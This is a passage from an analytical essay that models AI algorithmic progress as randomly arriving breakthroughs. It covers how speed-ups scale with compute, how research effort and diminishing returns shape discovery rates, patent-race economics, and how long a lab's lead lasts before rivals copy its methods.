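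Another commenter argued that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers, should also count as an efficiency gain, because a small model trained this way can match a larger one trained without it. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models gained about as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in compute. Gundlach's team and the 2024 study used pretraining loss, which doesn't capture this gain. Byrnes accepts that such methods matter but puts them in a separate category. A forecast of what AI can do still has to include them in A.

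### Better data

Ho takes the case for data mainly from Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about, and they spend billions of dollars on it. But Millidge thinks algorithms have started to matter more again, after developers mostly scaled up from 2022 to 2024.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ operations. On a set of fairly easy tests, newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes improved it 3.7-fold. Together they improved it by 1.57× a year, or about 15-fold over six years, well short of the 44-fold improvement they would have given if the two gains multiplied.

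This ratio may not hold at the frontier. Many of the model improvements were meant to keep very large training runs stable, so their benefit can't be measured at 10¹⁹ operations. Patel and Han also suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from worse text. According to Forethought, one study found that filtering helps less as compute grows, and that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. In that case the speed-up from filtering has a negative s and eventually falls below 1.

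The effects of research and compute can be hard to separate, as with OpenAI's latest models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that loss on OpenAI's own code fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) attributes most of this to long-term investment in research and compute. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that the company accumulated two years of research while it struggled to scale up, then applied it together with the delayed increase in compute. If some of the methods from that research have steeper scaling curves, part of the gain comes from combining them with more compute.

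### Putting S(C) into the model

To allow for scale-dependence, each fixed speed-up in the basic equation becomes a function of current training compute:

log E(t) = log E(0) + g × t + log S₁(C(t)) + … + log S_N(t)(C(t))

Today's methods are the reference here, so T has to be in the same units. If researchers find a breakthrough at time u, when it is worth S, and its slope is s, then its contribution at a later time t is

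log S(C(t)) = log S + s × g × (t − u)

The simulation now draws a slope as well as a size for each breakthrough. If every breakthrough in the worked example has a slope of 0.1, then with average luck E crosses the threshold after 5.4 years instead of 5.9. The latest possible crossing is still at 8.3 years. When several slopes are positive, the simple sum slightly understates E, because earlier advances act on compute that later ones have already multiplied.

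There is no good distribution to draw the slopes from. Most of the changes that Gundlach's team tested have slopes near zero, the transformer's is about 0.33, and filtering's may be negative. One steep slope matters more than many flat ones, because with the transformer's slope, a breakthrough that gives a 1.5-fold speed-up when researchers find it would give about a 9-fold speed-up four years later.

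So nobody can fully value a breakthrough when it is found. A lab that tests ideas only in small runs might reject the best ones, because a method with a steep curve can start out worse than the one it would replace. Davidson disagreed with Josephson's team, arguing that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer experiments now run at close to the largest scale. Josephson replied, in the article for Epoch AI, that a "small" experiment at a leading lab now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which may be enough to reveal the slope. This seems a fair answer for the richest labs, but not for a university group.

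Later discoveries also bring larger initial speed-ups. Forethought points out that if nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would beat the LSTM by perhaps 100-fold, so researchers would be very unlikely to overlook it. On the fitted curves, a transformer first tried at 10²⁰ operations would show a speed-up of about 280, compared with 14 at 10¹⁶. The distribution of speed-up sizes at discovery may therefore shift upwards as compute grows. A simulation that draws every S from the same distribution leaves out this shift.

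If compute stops growing, existing speed-ups stop growing too. Using the same team's figures, Forethought estimates that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 as compute actually grew. With compute held at 10¹⁸ operations, it would have doubled about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain would have come from the transformer. In the earlier example, algorithms appear to add 0.48 orders of magnitude a year, of which 0.2 comes from the transformer's speed-up growing with compute. A freeze on compute would reduce the total to 0.28 orders of magnitude a year, so reaching a threshold two orders of magnitude away would take 7.1 years instead of 4.2. A legal limit on the size of training runs would therefore hold back AI for longer than a forecast with fixed speed-ups implies.

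Forethought warns against extending this result to much larger computers. Each level of compute may make new methods worth using, so researchers might have far more left to discover if compute were frozen at 10³² operations than if it had been frozen at 10¹⁸. Reinforcement learning on reasoning may be one such method. It works by rewarding correct answers, so it needs a model that already gets some problems right, and small models rarely do.

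## How the arrival of breakthroughs depends on research effort

The worked example keeps the arrival rate at 0.5 breakthroughs a year, no matter how many people are looking for them. A more realistic model lets the rate depend on research effort (R) and on how far algorithms have already improved:

λ = θ × R^p × A^(−β)

This has the same form as the growth equation in *GATE*, with p and β in place of q and φ, but breakthroughs arrive at random. Doubling effort doubles the arrival rate if the effort exponent p is 1, but raises it by only 41% if p is 0.5. The usual argument for a value below 1 is that when two teams pursue the same idea, the slower one adds nothing. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.6, a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency cuts the arrival rate to a quarter, unless effort grows to compensate.

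### Why more researchers haven't brought faster growth

Economists needed something like β because research employment in industrialised countries had grown dramatically, while productivity was growing no faster than before. *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) showed that this contradicted growth models from around 1990, which implied that doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate of productivity.

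Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, describes two opposing effects. Past discoveries can make researchers more productive, but research may also resemble fishing in a pond, where each catch makes the next fish harder to find. If β is above 1, the second effect is stronger, and the absolute amount each researcher adds to A per year falls as A grows. If β is between 0 and 1, past discoveries help on balance, but too little for constant effort to keep the percentage growth rate constant. Constant effort produces constant percentage growth only when β is 0. Jones sets p to 1 in this model, so twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. He quotes William Petty, who argued in 1682 that an ingenious person is more likely to be found among 4 million people than among 400.

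Computer chips are the standard example of β at work. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If density doubled every two years for 44 years, it rose about four million-fold. With p = 1, an 18-fold rise in effort for a steady pace implies

β = log 18 / log 4,000,000 ≈ 0.2

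Ideas got harder to find, but slowly compared with how much chips improved. Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, reports an intense debate but considerable agreement that, in the data, constant research effort doesn't produce constant progress by the usual measure.

The same thing can happen in the breakthrough model. Suppose research effort doubles every year, p is 0.5 and β is 0.6. After four years effort has grown 16-fold, which on its own would multiply the arrival rate by 4. In the worked example, breakthroughs also raise A about tenfold over those four years, which divides the rate by 4. The extra effort therefore only keeps the rate at 0.5 a year. If effort stopped growing today, each breakthrough would lower the rate, and with average luck E would cross the five-order threshold after about 6.9 years instead of 5.9.

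Estimating p and β separately is difficult. According to *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), studies typically measure effort in research spending or full-time researchers, and output in patents or productivity. One method divides the growth rate of output by the growth rate of effort. When λ is steady, the result is p/β. This ratio is 0.83 in the example, but it would be the same with a p of 1 and a β of 1.2. Predictions from the two pairs differ only when effort departs from its trend. If effort suddenly doubled, λ would rise to 0.71 a year with the example's p of 0.5, and to 1 a year with a p of 1.

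### Breakthroughs as new records

The arrival rate can also be derived from a model of search. Suppose each research project produces a method of random quality, drawn from a fixed distribution, and labs use only the best method so far. A breakthrough is then a new record. After N projects, each is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the latest one sets a record is 1/N. The expected number of records is therefore

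1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N ≈ ln N + 0.58

| Projects | Expected records |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 |

Running ten times as many projects adds only 2.3 records, whatever distribution the projects draw from. *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994) derives this result in a setting where a record earns a patent. The arrival rate of records is the number of projects this year divided by the number so far. With constant effort, it falls to 0.1 a year after ten years and 0.05 after twenty. Holding the rate at 0.5 a year requires the total number of projects so far to grow by about 65% a year.

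In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), Kortum tried to explain why American patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant while research employment rose sixfold in four decades. A search model explains the flat patent count whatever the distribution of the quality of new techniques. Steady productivity growth also requires the average patent to bring the same percentage improvement however advanced the technology already is, and Kortum proved that only a Pareto distribution has this property.

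If quality follows a Pareto distribution, its logarithm follows an exponential distribution, which is memoryless. Each record therefore exceeds the previous one by an independent exponential step in log A, as in the worked example. With a mean step of 0.5, tenfold more research adds 2.3 × 0.5 = 1.15 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 14. That is a very strong response by economic standards. Kortum notes that statistical estimates for ordinary productivity generally imply a gain of less than 26% from tenfold more research.

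The search model reproduces the breakthroughs' sizes and average rate, but their timing is less random. *Innovation as a search process*, a lecture note on Kortum's model, multiplies the number of ideas that researchers have each year by the chance that an idea beats the current best. In the notation used here, this product gives the arrival-rate equation with p = 1 and β equal to the exponent of the Pareto distribution, which is 0.87 in the worked example. A heavier tail means a smaller β, so the difficulty of finding ideas grows more slowly.

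A large breakthrough therefore makes the next one less likely for a while, but the chance rises again as research effort grows. In the basic model, there is a 14% chance of no breakthrough in four years. If instead labs search for better methods, research grows by 65% a year, and today's best method is about as good as one would expect from the research done so far, the arrival rate would climb from 0.5 to 3.7 a year over four years without a breakthrough. The chance of going that long without one is then only about 0.2%. The standard deviation of log A due to luck also levels off at 0.64 orders of magnitude, while in the basic model it reaches 1.2 after 5.9 years and keeps growing. This roughly halves the spread of arrival dates that comes from luck.

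These results assume that researchers always draw from the same distribution. In reality, according to the lecture note, researchers learn from each advance and direct their search towards better methods. If the worst method they would try improves in step with the best one, β falls to 0 and a constant number of researchers makes breakthroughs at a constant rate. The AI benchmark records described earlier support this view, since the gaps between them grow far more slowly than they would if researchers drew from a fixed distribution.

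We can also reconcile the model with the data by giving each part of an AI system its own record. Kortum does this for an economy with many kinds of goods, each with its own best technique. If 1,000 projects were spread evenly over 20 components, such as the optimizer and the attention mechanism, they would produce about 4.5 records per component and about 90 for the whole system, compared with 7.5 for a single search. Ten times the effort would still add only 2.3 records per component, but 46 for the system. This seems to describe the NanoGPT speedrun better, since entrants set dozens of records by improving different parts of one program.

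### Logarithmic returns without records

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher inferred a similar law from the history of science in *Scientific Progress* (1978). He observed that first-rate discoveries accumulate at a steady pace while resources grow exponentially, and concluded that the number of discoveries rises with the logarithm of resources. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing about the law for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives new drugs as another example. The US has approved them at a roughly constant rate even though research budgets have grown exponentially.

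Cotton-Barratt's explanation assumes that a field contains many separate problems whose difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude, and that harder problems aren't systematically more valuable. Suppose ten problems take between 1 and 10 person-years each, ten more take 10 to 100, and another ten take 100 to 1,000. Researchers who start with the easiest will finish the first ten after about 40 person-years, twenty after about 430 and all thirty after about 4,300, so each tenfold increase in total effort solves ten more problems. Every solution counts here, not only those that set a record. The gain from tenfold effort depends on how many problems there are at each level of difficulty, so it needn't be 2.3.

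The logarithmic law can hold approximately even when researchers don't know in advance which problems are easy. In one of Cotton-Barratt's examples, they work on 100 problems in parallel, each 5% harder than the last. As total effort rises from 200 to 1,000 units, the value of an extra unit falls to about a quarter of its earlier level, while the law predicts a fifth.

He excludes fields in which one discovery is much larger than the next biggest, because returns would jump when someone made that discovery. AI may be such a field if a few advances like the transformer provide most of the progress. In that case, the law could still describe the expected number of breakthroughs, but A would not grow smoothly.

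It also works less well at the start of a field. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that counted first-rate contributors and found a logarithmic law in mature fields but a square-root law in new ones. If total effort doubles every year, the logarithmic law gives a constant λ, while the square-root law makes λ grow by 41% a year. After four years, λ is four times as high under the square-root law, so a forecaster has to decide whether AI research is still young. AI algorithms have improved quickly enough to make that plausible. However, the number of first-rate contributors, which the study counted, may be a poor measure of progress.

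### A simulation in which gains add up

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Model, designed a simulation that tracks individual experiments. According to *Pseudocode for the model*, it starts with a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. Each has its own design, programming, running and analysis times and a multiplier for algorithmic efficiency, all drawn from lognormal distributions. Ten research teams choose experiments from the pool, and each team can run up to three at once.

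A team's skill at choosing, or "taste", is a number T. The team picks T experiments at random and carries out the one with the highest multiplier per week of work. A time step begins whenever a team finishes a piece of work. Suppose a team with a taste of 3 has two experiments running and no results to analyse. It has room for a third, so it draws three candidates:

| Candidate | Efficiency multiplier | Weeks of work | Multiplier per week |
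|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.02 | 2 | 0.51 |
| B | 1.10 | 4 | 0.28 |
| C | 1.50 | 6 | 0.25 |

The team chooses A, spends a week and a half designing and programming it, and starts the run. Physical compute has grown in the meantime, so the simulation raises effective compute. It also updates how much AI helps with each stage of the work except the run itself, and then the step ends. When the run finishes, the team spends another half week on analysis, and the simulation multiplies total algorithmic efficiency by 1.02.

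Choosing A looks like a mistake. C adds 0.18 orders of magnitude for six weeks of work, nearly seven times as much per week as A. The rule divides the multiplier by time, and since most multipliers are close to 1, it mainly favours quick experiments. Dividing the logarithm of the multiplier by time would fix this. The notes describe a different flaw, that the rule doesn't account for how long an experiment runs.

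With a better rule, taste would have logarithmic returns too. If log gains are exponentially distributed and a team with taste T picks the largest of T candidates, its average gain is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T times the average for a random choice. This is 1.8 times for a taste of 3 and 2.9 times for a taste of 10. The formula is the same as the one for records, but here the team makes a new choice for every experiment, and all the gains accumulate.

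Ideas therefore get harder to find only as the pool runs out of good ones. If an experiment takes three months, ten teams can complete about 120 a year, so a pool of 10,000 would last more than 80 years. In the arrival-rate equation, β starts close to 0 and p is close to 1, because ten times as many teams would find nearly ten times as many improvements. Under record search, they would find 2.3 more improvements. Lifland set the constants so that a typical run without AI help looks reasonable, which determines today's pace but not how much extra effort would change it.

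In his notes, he also considers letting later improvements partly or completely replace earlier ones, or strengthen them, and suggests that this might fit history better. It probably would, because a new optimizer usually replaces the old one, and in the ablation experiments on transformers, the combined gain was well below the product of the separate gains.

### Counting research instead of years

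Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, leaves out individual breakthroughs and treats AI research as a series of attempts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), all of which have failed so far. In the version that Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* explains, each calendar year is one trial with the same unknown chance of success. If the forecaster would have given the very first trial a chance f, then after n failures, in the simplest case,

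P(the next trial succeeds) = 1 / (1/f + n)

Davidson looks for a more sensible starting value than f = 1/2, which gives Laplace's rule of succession and would have implied a 50% chance of AGI in the field's first year. With f at 1/300 and trials counted from 1956, when the field began, the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is about 4%. Davidson's central estimate for the same period was about 8%, and other plausible choices gave 1% to 18%.

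A trial can also be a researcher-year or an amount of compute. A year with twice as many researchers then counts as twice as many trials. Once n is much larger than 1/f, doubling the total research so far gives a 50% chance of success. In record search, doubling the number of projects likewise gives a 50% chance that the best one is among the new ones.

Based on elapsed time, the Lindy estimate of the median wait for the next advance as important as the transformer was nine years. If yearly research effort has doubled every two years since 2017, researchers will match all the work done since then in about two more years, which becomes the new median wait. Measuring research instead of time can therefore change the estimate more than any refinement of the formula.

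According to Epoch AI, Davidson's approach implies an 11% chance of AGI by 2050 and 20% by 2100. These figures are low partly because the method uses so little evidence. It counts a year without AGI as a failure whether AI barely improved or learned to do half of a programmer's job. The method is better suited to a forecaster who thinks AGI requires an insight that researchers haven't found, and who has no idea how close they are to finding it.

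### What an improvement costs

The NanoGPT speedrun provides one of the few direct measurements of effort. In July 2026, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. They had spent about 140 hours on speed-ups totaling 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also asked a language model to estimate the hours behind every record from its code and discussion. The estimates came to 10 hours per 1%, which METR raised to 16 because the model had underestimated the hours for the six records the contributors described. At $150 an hour, a 1% speed-up costs roughly $2,500.

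One contributor spent about 20 hours on dead ends around a single record, while carrying out a good idea could take as little as 10 minutes. The estimate of 16 hours is probably too low. METR did not count another 500 hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over his 18 records, that time would add 28 hours to each, more than doubling the time per record if his records otherwise took the average of 24 hours.

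METR found that the cost of a 1% gain stayed about the same while the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. If p is 1, this puts β near 0, but METR doubts that the cost would stay constant over a wider range. Before the record reached 3 minutes, a 1% gain cost only about $200, because contributors were mostly importing techniques that others had already developed. Including that period would put β at around 1 or higher. METR had good reason to leave it out, since the early figures omit the work of inventing those techniques, but that leaves very little evidence, covering only one doubling of speed.

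The figure of 16 hours per 1% improvement can't apply to a large AI company. At that rate, one person would achieve a tenfold improvement in about 3,700 hours, less than two years of work, and a company with 1,000 researchers would improve its algorithms by hundreds of orders of magnitude a year. At least one of three explanations must hold, and probably all do: duplicated work takes away most of the benefit of a large staff, ideas get harder to find outside that narrow range, and a 1% gain takes far more work on a frontier model than on a model that trains in two minutes.

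### Has the discovery rate risen?

AI agents have recently added a lot of effort to some kinds of research, which allows a rough test of the arrival-rate equation. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looks for a change in pace around January 2026 in three fields.

The change is clear in computer security. Researchers reported 6 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in all of 2025, and 39 in 2026 by early August. Microsoft's yearly rate rose to about 2.5 times its 2025 level. These counts give trivial and dangerous flaws equal weight, though. Disclosed vulnerabilities rose 45% in the first half of 2026 from the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited rose only 10%. That gap may narrow, because attackers can exploit a flaw months after it is disclosed.

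METR found a smaller acceleration in mathematics. The monthly number of combinatorics papers doubled between January and July, and AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November suggests that METR underestimated the acceleration.

For algorithms, none of seven series shows a clear change:

| Series | What it measures | Recent pace |
|---|---|---|
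| NanoGPT speedrun | Time to train a small language model | Regular progress since September 2025, five AI contributions |
| CIFAR-10 speedrun | Time to train an image classifier | AI set the latest accepted record, about 23% faster |
| Hutter Prize | Compression of a Wikipedia file | No record since October 2023 |
| Gurobi | Speed of a commercial optimization program | Yearly gains of 13%, 9%, 13% and 1% from 2022 to 2025 |
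| MIPLIB | Best solutions to hard optimization problems | No rise in the rate |
| Stockfish | Strength of a chess program on fixed hardware | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 |
| Matrix multiplication | Proven limit on the number of steps for very large matrices | Six tiny improvements since 2010 |

METR offers several explanations. Companies have spent heavily on finding vulnerabilities, AI may be better at some kinds of problem than others, and some of the data are poor. AI agents collected the data, and METR expects that mistakes remain. Secrecy alone could explain the flat algorithm series, since companies have good reason to publish security fixes and hide better training methods. The sudden improvement in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 fits this explanation. The breakthrough model's λ may therefore look constant in public records while it is rising inside the leading companies.

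### Researchers or chips

Research effort combines labour with experimental compute, and a forecast depends on which one limits discovery. In one example from Lifland's simulation, each experiment runs for 8 weeks and needs 2 weeks of a team's work. A team running three experiments per 10-week cycle works for 6 weeks and waits for results for the other 4. Halving the work per experiment shortens the cycle to 9 weeks and yields only 11% more experiments. If each experiment instead needs 6 weeks of work, the team is always busy and completes one every 6 weeks. Halving the work then yields 64% more experiments.

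*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes that experimental compute is the only input that matters for algorithmic progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker call this plausible and say they chose it mainly to simplify the model. Algorithmic progress is then proportional in the long run to the growth of experimental compute. The assumption also rules out a runaway acceleration in which AI researchers keep improving algorithms without more chips.

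An appendix to the same paper adds human labour. With L for labour and X for experimental compute, research effort becomes

R = L^α × X^(1−α)

and the long-run growth of log A is p/β × (α × growth of log L + (1 − α) × growth of log X). The exponent α is 0 if only compute matters and 1 if only labour does. Suppose that experimental compute grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year and labour by 0.1, or about 26%:

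| α | Algorithmic progress if compute growth halves | Algorithmic progress if labour growth doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% slower | no change |
| 0.5 | 43% slower | 14% faster |
| 1 | no change | twice as fast |

Even when labour and compute matter equally, a compute slowdown slows progress almost as much as when only compute matters, because compute has been growing much faster than labour. In the formula, either input can also make up for a shortage of the other. This overstates how well labour can replace compute if teams can't run an experiment without a minimum number of chips.

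Published research doesn't suggest that most ideas need many chips. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the compute used to develop 36 innovations that went into training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been developed with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, and about half with no more than eight H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no compute because they were faster ways to do mathematically identical work, though testing them could still require a lot of hardware. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips.

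But the compute used per innovation grew 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If experimental compute grows 3.6-fold a year, like that of recent training runs, a lab can still run about 1.4 times as many such experiments each year as the year before. If growth slowed to below 2.5-fold, that number would fall. This assumes that researchers need the extra compute, but they may be using it only because they have it. Barnett's figures also omit failed experiments and most later tests at scale, so they understate the compute a leading lab uses to find a method it can trust.

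Compute clearly isn't the constraint in the NanoGPT speedrun. Each of the two contributors spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Prime Intellect's agents gained 2% from thousands of training runs, which also suggests that compute isn't the constraint. More hours of work won't necessarily help either if the taste to choose good experiments is missing.

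Past data from the leading companies can't show whether compute or labour limits the rate of discovery, because their staff and computing budgets grew together. Telling them apart would require a change in one input without the other. If a company opened a large new data centre with the same staff and its rate of discovery jumped within months, compute had been the limit. Labour had been the limit if the rate jumped after a hiring wave, or after AI took over more of the programming, while the number of chips grew as before. Companies could also check how long experiments wait for chips. If finished designs wait weeks, another researcher would mostly make the queue longer. More chips would add little to λ if the existing ones stand idle or run experiments that nobody expects to work.

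## Which lab makes the next breakthrough, and how fast others get it

So far, λ has been the arrival rate of breakthroughs across the whole field. A forecast for a single lab also depends on which lab makes each breakthrough and when the others get it, because each lab does its own research and keeps some discoveries to itself.

### Dividing discoveries among labs

Suppose each lab searches independently, and lab i makes breakthroughs at the rate θ × R_i^p, where θ now includes how hard ideas have become to find. In a short interval dt, lab i makes one with probability θ × R_i^p × dt, and the probability that any lab does is the sum of such terms. Dividing the first by the second gives the chance that a new breakthrough came from lab i:

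P(lab i makes the next breakthrough) = R_i^p / (R₁^p + R₂^p + …)

The result is the same at every moment, so a long wait gives no clue about which lab will end it. Here are the chances for four labs with efforts in the ratio 4:2:1:1:

| Lab | Effort | Chance if p = 1 | Chance if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 50% | 37% |
| B | 2 | 25% | 26% |
| C | 1 | 12.5% | 18.5% |
| D | 1 | 12.5% | 18.5% |

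The chance that lab A makes none of the next three breakthroughs is 12.5% if p is 1 and 25% if p is 0.5.

With p = 0.5, the four labs' rates add up to θ × (2 + 1.41 + 1 + 1) = 5.41θ. If the labs merged, the rate would be θ × √8 = 2.83θ, so separate labs find 1.9 times as many breakthroughs with the same total effort. This assumes that returns diminish within each lab, for example because its researchers compete for the same chips. If returns instead diminish across the field, because everyone pursues the same ideas, the field's rate is θ × (R₁ + R₂ + …)^p. A merger then doesn't change the rate, and lab A makes half the breakthroughs even with p = 0.5.

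The two cases also differ if lab A doubles its effort. When returns diminish within each lab, the field's rate of discovery rises by 15%, lab A's share goes from 37% to 45%, and the other labs discover as much as before. When returns diminish across the field, the rate rises by 22% and lab A's share goes from 50% to 67%. The other labs then make 18% fewer discoveries because lab A gets to some of their ideas first. In practice, returns probably diminish in both ways. Labs that keep secrets also rediscover one another's methods, so adding up their discoveries overstates how much the field learns.

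Large labs have historically dominated. Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, found that Google, OpenAI and Meta had developed a large fraction of the innovations behind language models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) adds that scaling laws and reasoning models came from organisations with plenty of compute, but it also credits the much smaller DeepSeek with notable methods, including a new form of attention. If one group of labs puts in ten times the effort of another, the smaller group should make 9% of breakthroughs with p = 1 and 24% with p = 0.5. A list of famous innovations is too short and subjective to show which value of p fits better. The formula also assumes that researchers are equally productive, but OpenAI and Anthropic can probably hire better ones, since they pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does after adjusting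 for living costs.

### What patent-race models predict

The formula takes each lab's effort as given. Economists who study patent races use the same arrival rates but let firms choose how much to spend. In the model of Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, identical firms each pay an amount x at the start, which buys a success rate h. The first to succeed wins a prize worth V. If the rivals' success rates add up to a and the interest rate is r, a firm's expected profit is

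V × h / (a + h + r) − x

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, had firms pay x every year until someone succeeds. Leaving out any fixed cost, expected profit becomes

(V × h − x) / (a + h + r)

This change reverses the effect of competition on each firm's spending. In Loury's model, another rival makes each firm less likely to win, so firms spend less. In Lee and Wilde's, the rival also shortens the time for which each firm has to pay, and firms spend more. For example, if h is the square root of x (p = 0.5) and there is no interest, going from two firms to four cuts each firm's spending by 25% in Loury's model and raises it by 65% in Lee and Wilde's. The first discovery comes sooner in both. AI labs have both kinds of cost, since they sign long contracts for data centres but pay salaries as they go.

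Whether leaders or followers try harder depends on the details of the race. A firm that already dominates a market gains less from a new product, because the new product replaces profits it already has, but it has more to lose if a rival gets there first. According to Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, the fear of losing the market can be the stronger incentive when the biggest spender is certain to get the patent. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, showed that under uncertainty the incumbent can invest less than the challenger and win less than half the time. But Gilbert notes that this result requires the invention to make the old product uncompetitive. If the old product remains a close substitute, the incumbent may invest more than twice as much as the challenger.

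In these models, as in the breakthrough model, past research gives a firm no advantage. In races with several stages, one firm can be ahead. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found that the leader in a two-stage race works harder than the follower, and that both work harder still if the follower catches up. In the extreme case in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, where both firms would lose money by racing to the end, even the smallest head start makes the follower give up.

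Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, thought this fitted real races badly. Celera Genomics, for instance, started as the underdog in the race to sequence the human genome and still finished a draft before the public project. He made the success rate depend on accumulated knowledge as well as current effort:

success rate = λ × u + γ × z^ψ

Here u is current effort, z is the stock of knowledge, and the constants λ and γ set how much each contributes (this λ isn't the arrival rate). A leader can now ease off and rely on what it knows, and the follower eventually works harder. But if knowledge has increasing returns, the follower may work less at first.

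Reinganum's result seems relevant to AI because new AI models quickly displace old ones. But the simple theoretical models leave out a leading lab's ability to spend its higher revenue on more compute, and AI has no final prize that ends the race. The theory therefore doesn't justify assuming that leaders pull away or that followers catch up. A simulation could include both cases, the first by letting past effort raise a lab's breakthrough rate and the second by having labs that fall behind spend more.

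### How methods leave a lab

Rivals learn about a lab's discovery from published papers, from researchers who change jobs or talk to friends, and by studying released products. Patents give little protection in many industries, and Gilbert observes that inventors may then prefer secrecy, hoping for a head start on imitators.

Sometimes a rival needs very little information to come close to reproducing a breakthrough. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, far outperformed earlier systems in late 2020. Academics who knew only its broad design came close to reproducing it within seven months, according to Epoch AI. Their system, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half the training compute. It came out on the same day as the paper that revealed AlphaFold 2's full method.

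Reasoning models spread faster, with several labs following OpenAI's o1 within months. DeepSeek-R1 needed only about a tenth of the compute that Epoch AI tentatively attributes to o1. According to word of mouth cited in the Epoch AI essay, Anthropic reimplemented the idea about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. Knowing that an approach works may help other labs a great deal, because they can then commit staff to something they would otherwise have considered a gamble.

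These imitation times start when the public first hears of the method. OpenAI had a prototype reasoning model in 2023 but didn't announce o1 until the autumn of 2024, so its lead lasted at least several months longer than they suggest. The relevant delay for a forecast is the secret period plus the time other labs take to copy the method.

Distillation lets a rival copy what a model does without learning how its developer built it. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens this way. Epoch guesses that distillation reduces the compute a lab needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold. Labs can make distillation harder. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes new defences at Anthropic and reports that DeepSeek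 is struggling because Western labs hide their models' reasoning.

Epoch AI doubts that imitation can make up for having ten times less compute. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which they presumably wouldn't do if they could copy everything they needed. The richest labs also take ideas from smaller labs' papers and hire their researchers.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure what labs keep to themselves. They compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on one test of knowledge and reasoning, and attributed differences in score to compute, progress shared by all developers, a fixed advantage for each developer, and a remainder for each model. Shared progress made compute 7.5 times as effective over the period. Some developers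 also had large advantages of their own. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got 60 times as much. But for the best models, compute explained 80–90% of performance.

The developer advantages include the effects of better data and training on other models' answers, so they overstate the effect of secret algorithms. They could also understate it, because the statistical model gives each developer one fixed advantage for the whole period. If a lab has a breakthrough to itself for six months, most of the benefit is counted in the variation that developer and date don't explain. That variation is large, with models near the top of the range using compute 41 times as efficiently as those near the bottom.

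### How long a lead lasts

Let d be the delay, in years, between a lab's discovery and the moment when its rivals can use it. The lab's exclusive breakthroughs are then the ones it made in the last d years. On average there are λ_i × d of them, where λ_i is the lab's own arrival rate, and the chance that it has at least one is

1 − e^(−λ_i × d)

In the worked example, the field makes 0.5 breakthroughs a year with a mean log S of 0.5. If lab A makes half of them, λ_A is 0.25 a year:

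| Delay | Chance that lab A has an exclusive breakthrough | Chance that any lab has one | Lab A's average advantage over a lab that only copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1% | 2% | 1.01× |
| 3 months | 6% | 12% | 1.07× |
| 7 months | 14% | 25% | 1.18× |
| 2 years | 39% | 63% | 1.78× |

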